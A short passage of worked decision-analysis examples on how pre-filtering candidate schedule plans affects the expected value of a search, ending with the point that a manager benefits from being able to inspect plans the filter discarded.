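In the example with values from $0 to $30,000, suppose a free filter removes every plan worth less than $15,000. Searching one plan at a time then nets $27,000 instead of $25,757. Even if the filter also discarded half of the plans worth more than $25,000, perhaps because they looked unusual, the search would still net about $26,100. The filter would do more harm than good only if it discarded more than 60% of those plans.

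These filtering mistakes are tolerable only because the pool contains many good plans. If drivers would accept just one of the 200 plans, and it were worth $30,000 more than the current schedule, a 10% chance of discarding it would cost the firm $3,000 on average. Asking to see more plans wouldn't help, because the manager sees only those that passed the filter. The manager should therefore also be able to open the discarded plans, sorted by the reason for rejection, so that if one reason is wrong, the plans it removed can still be found.
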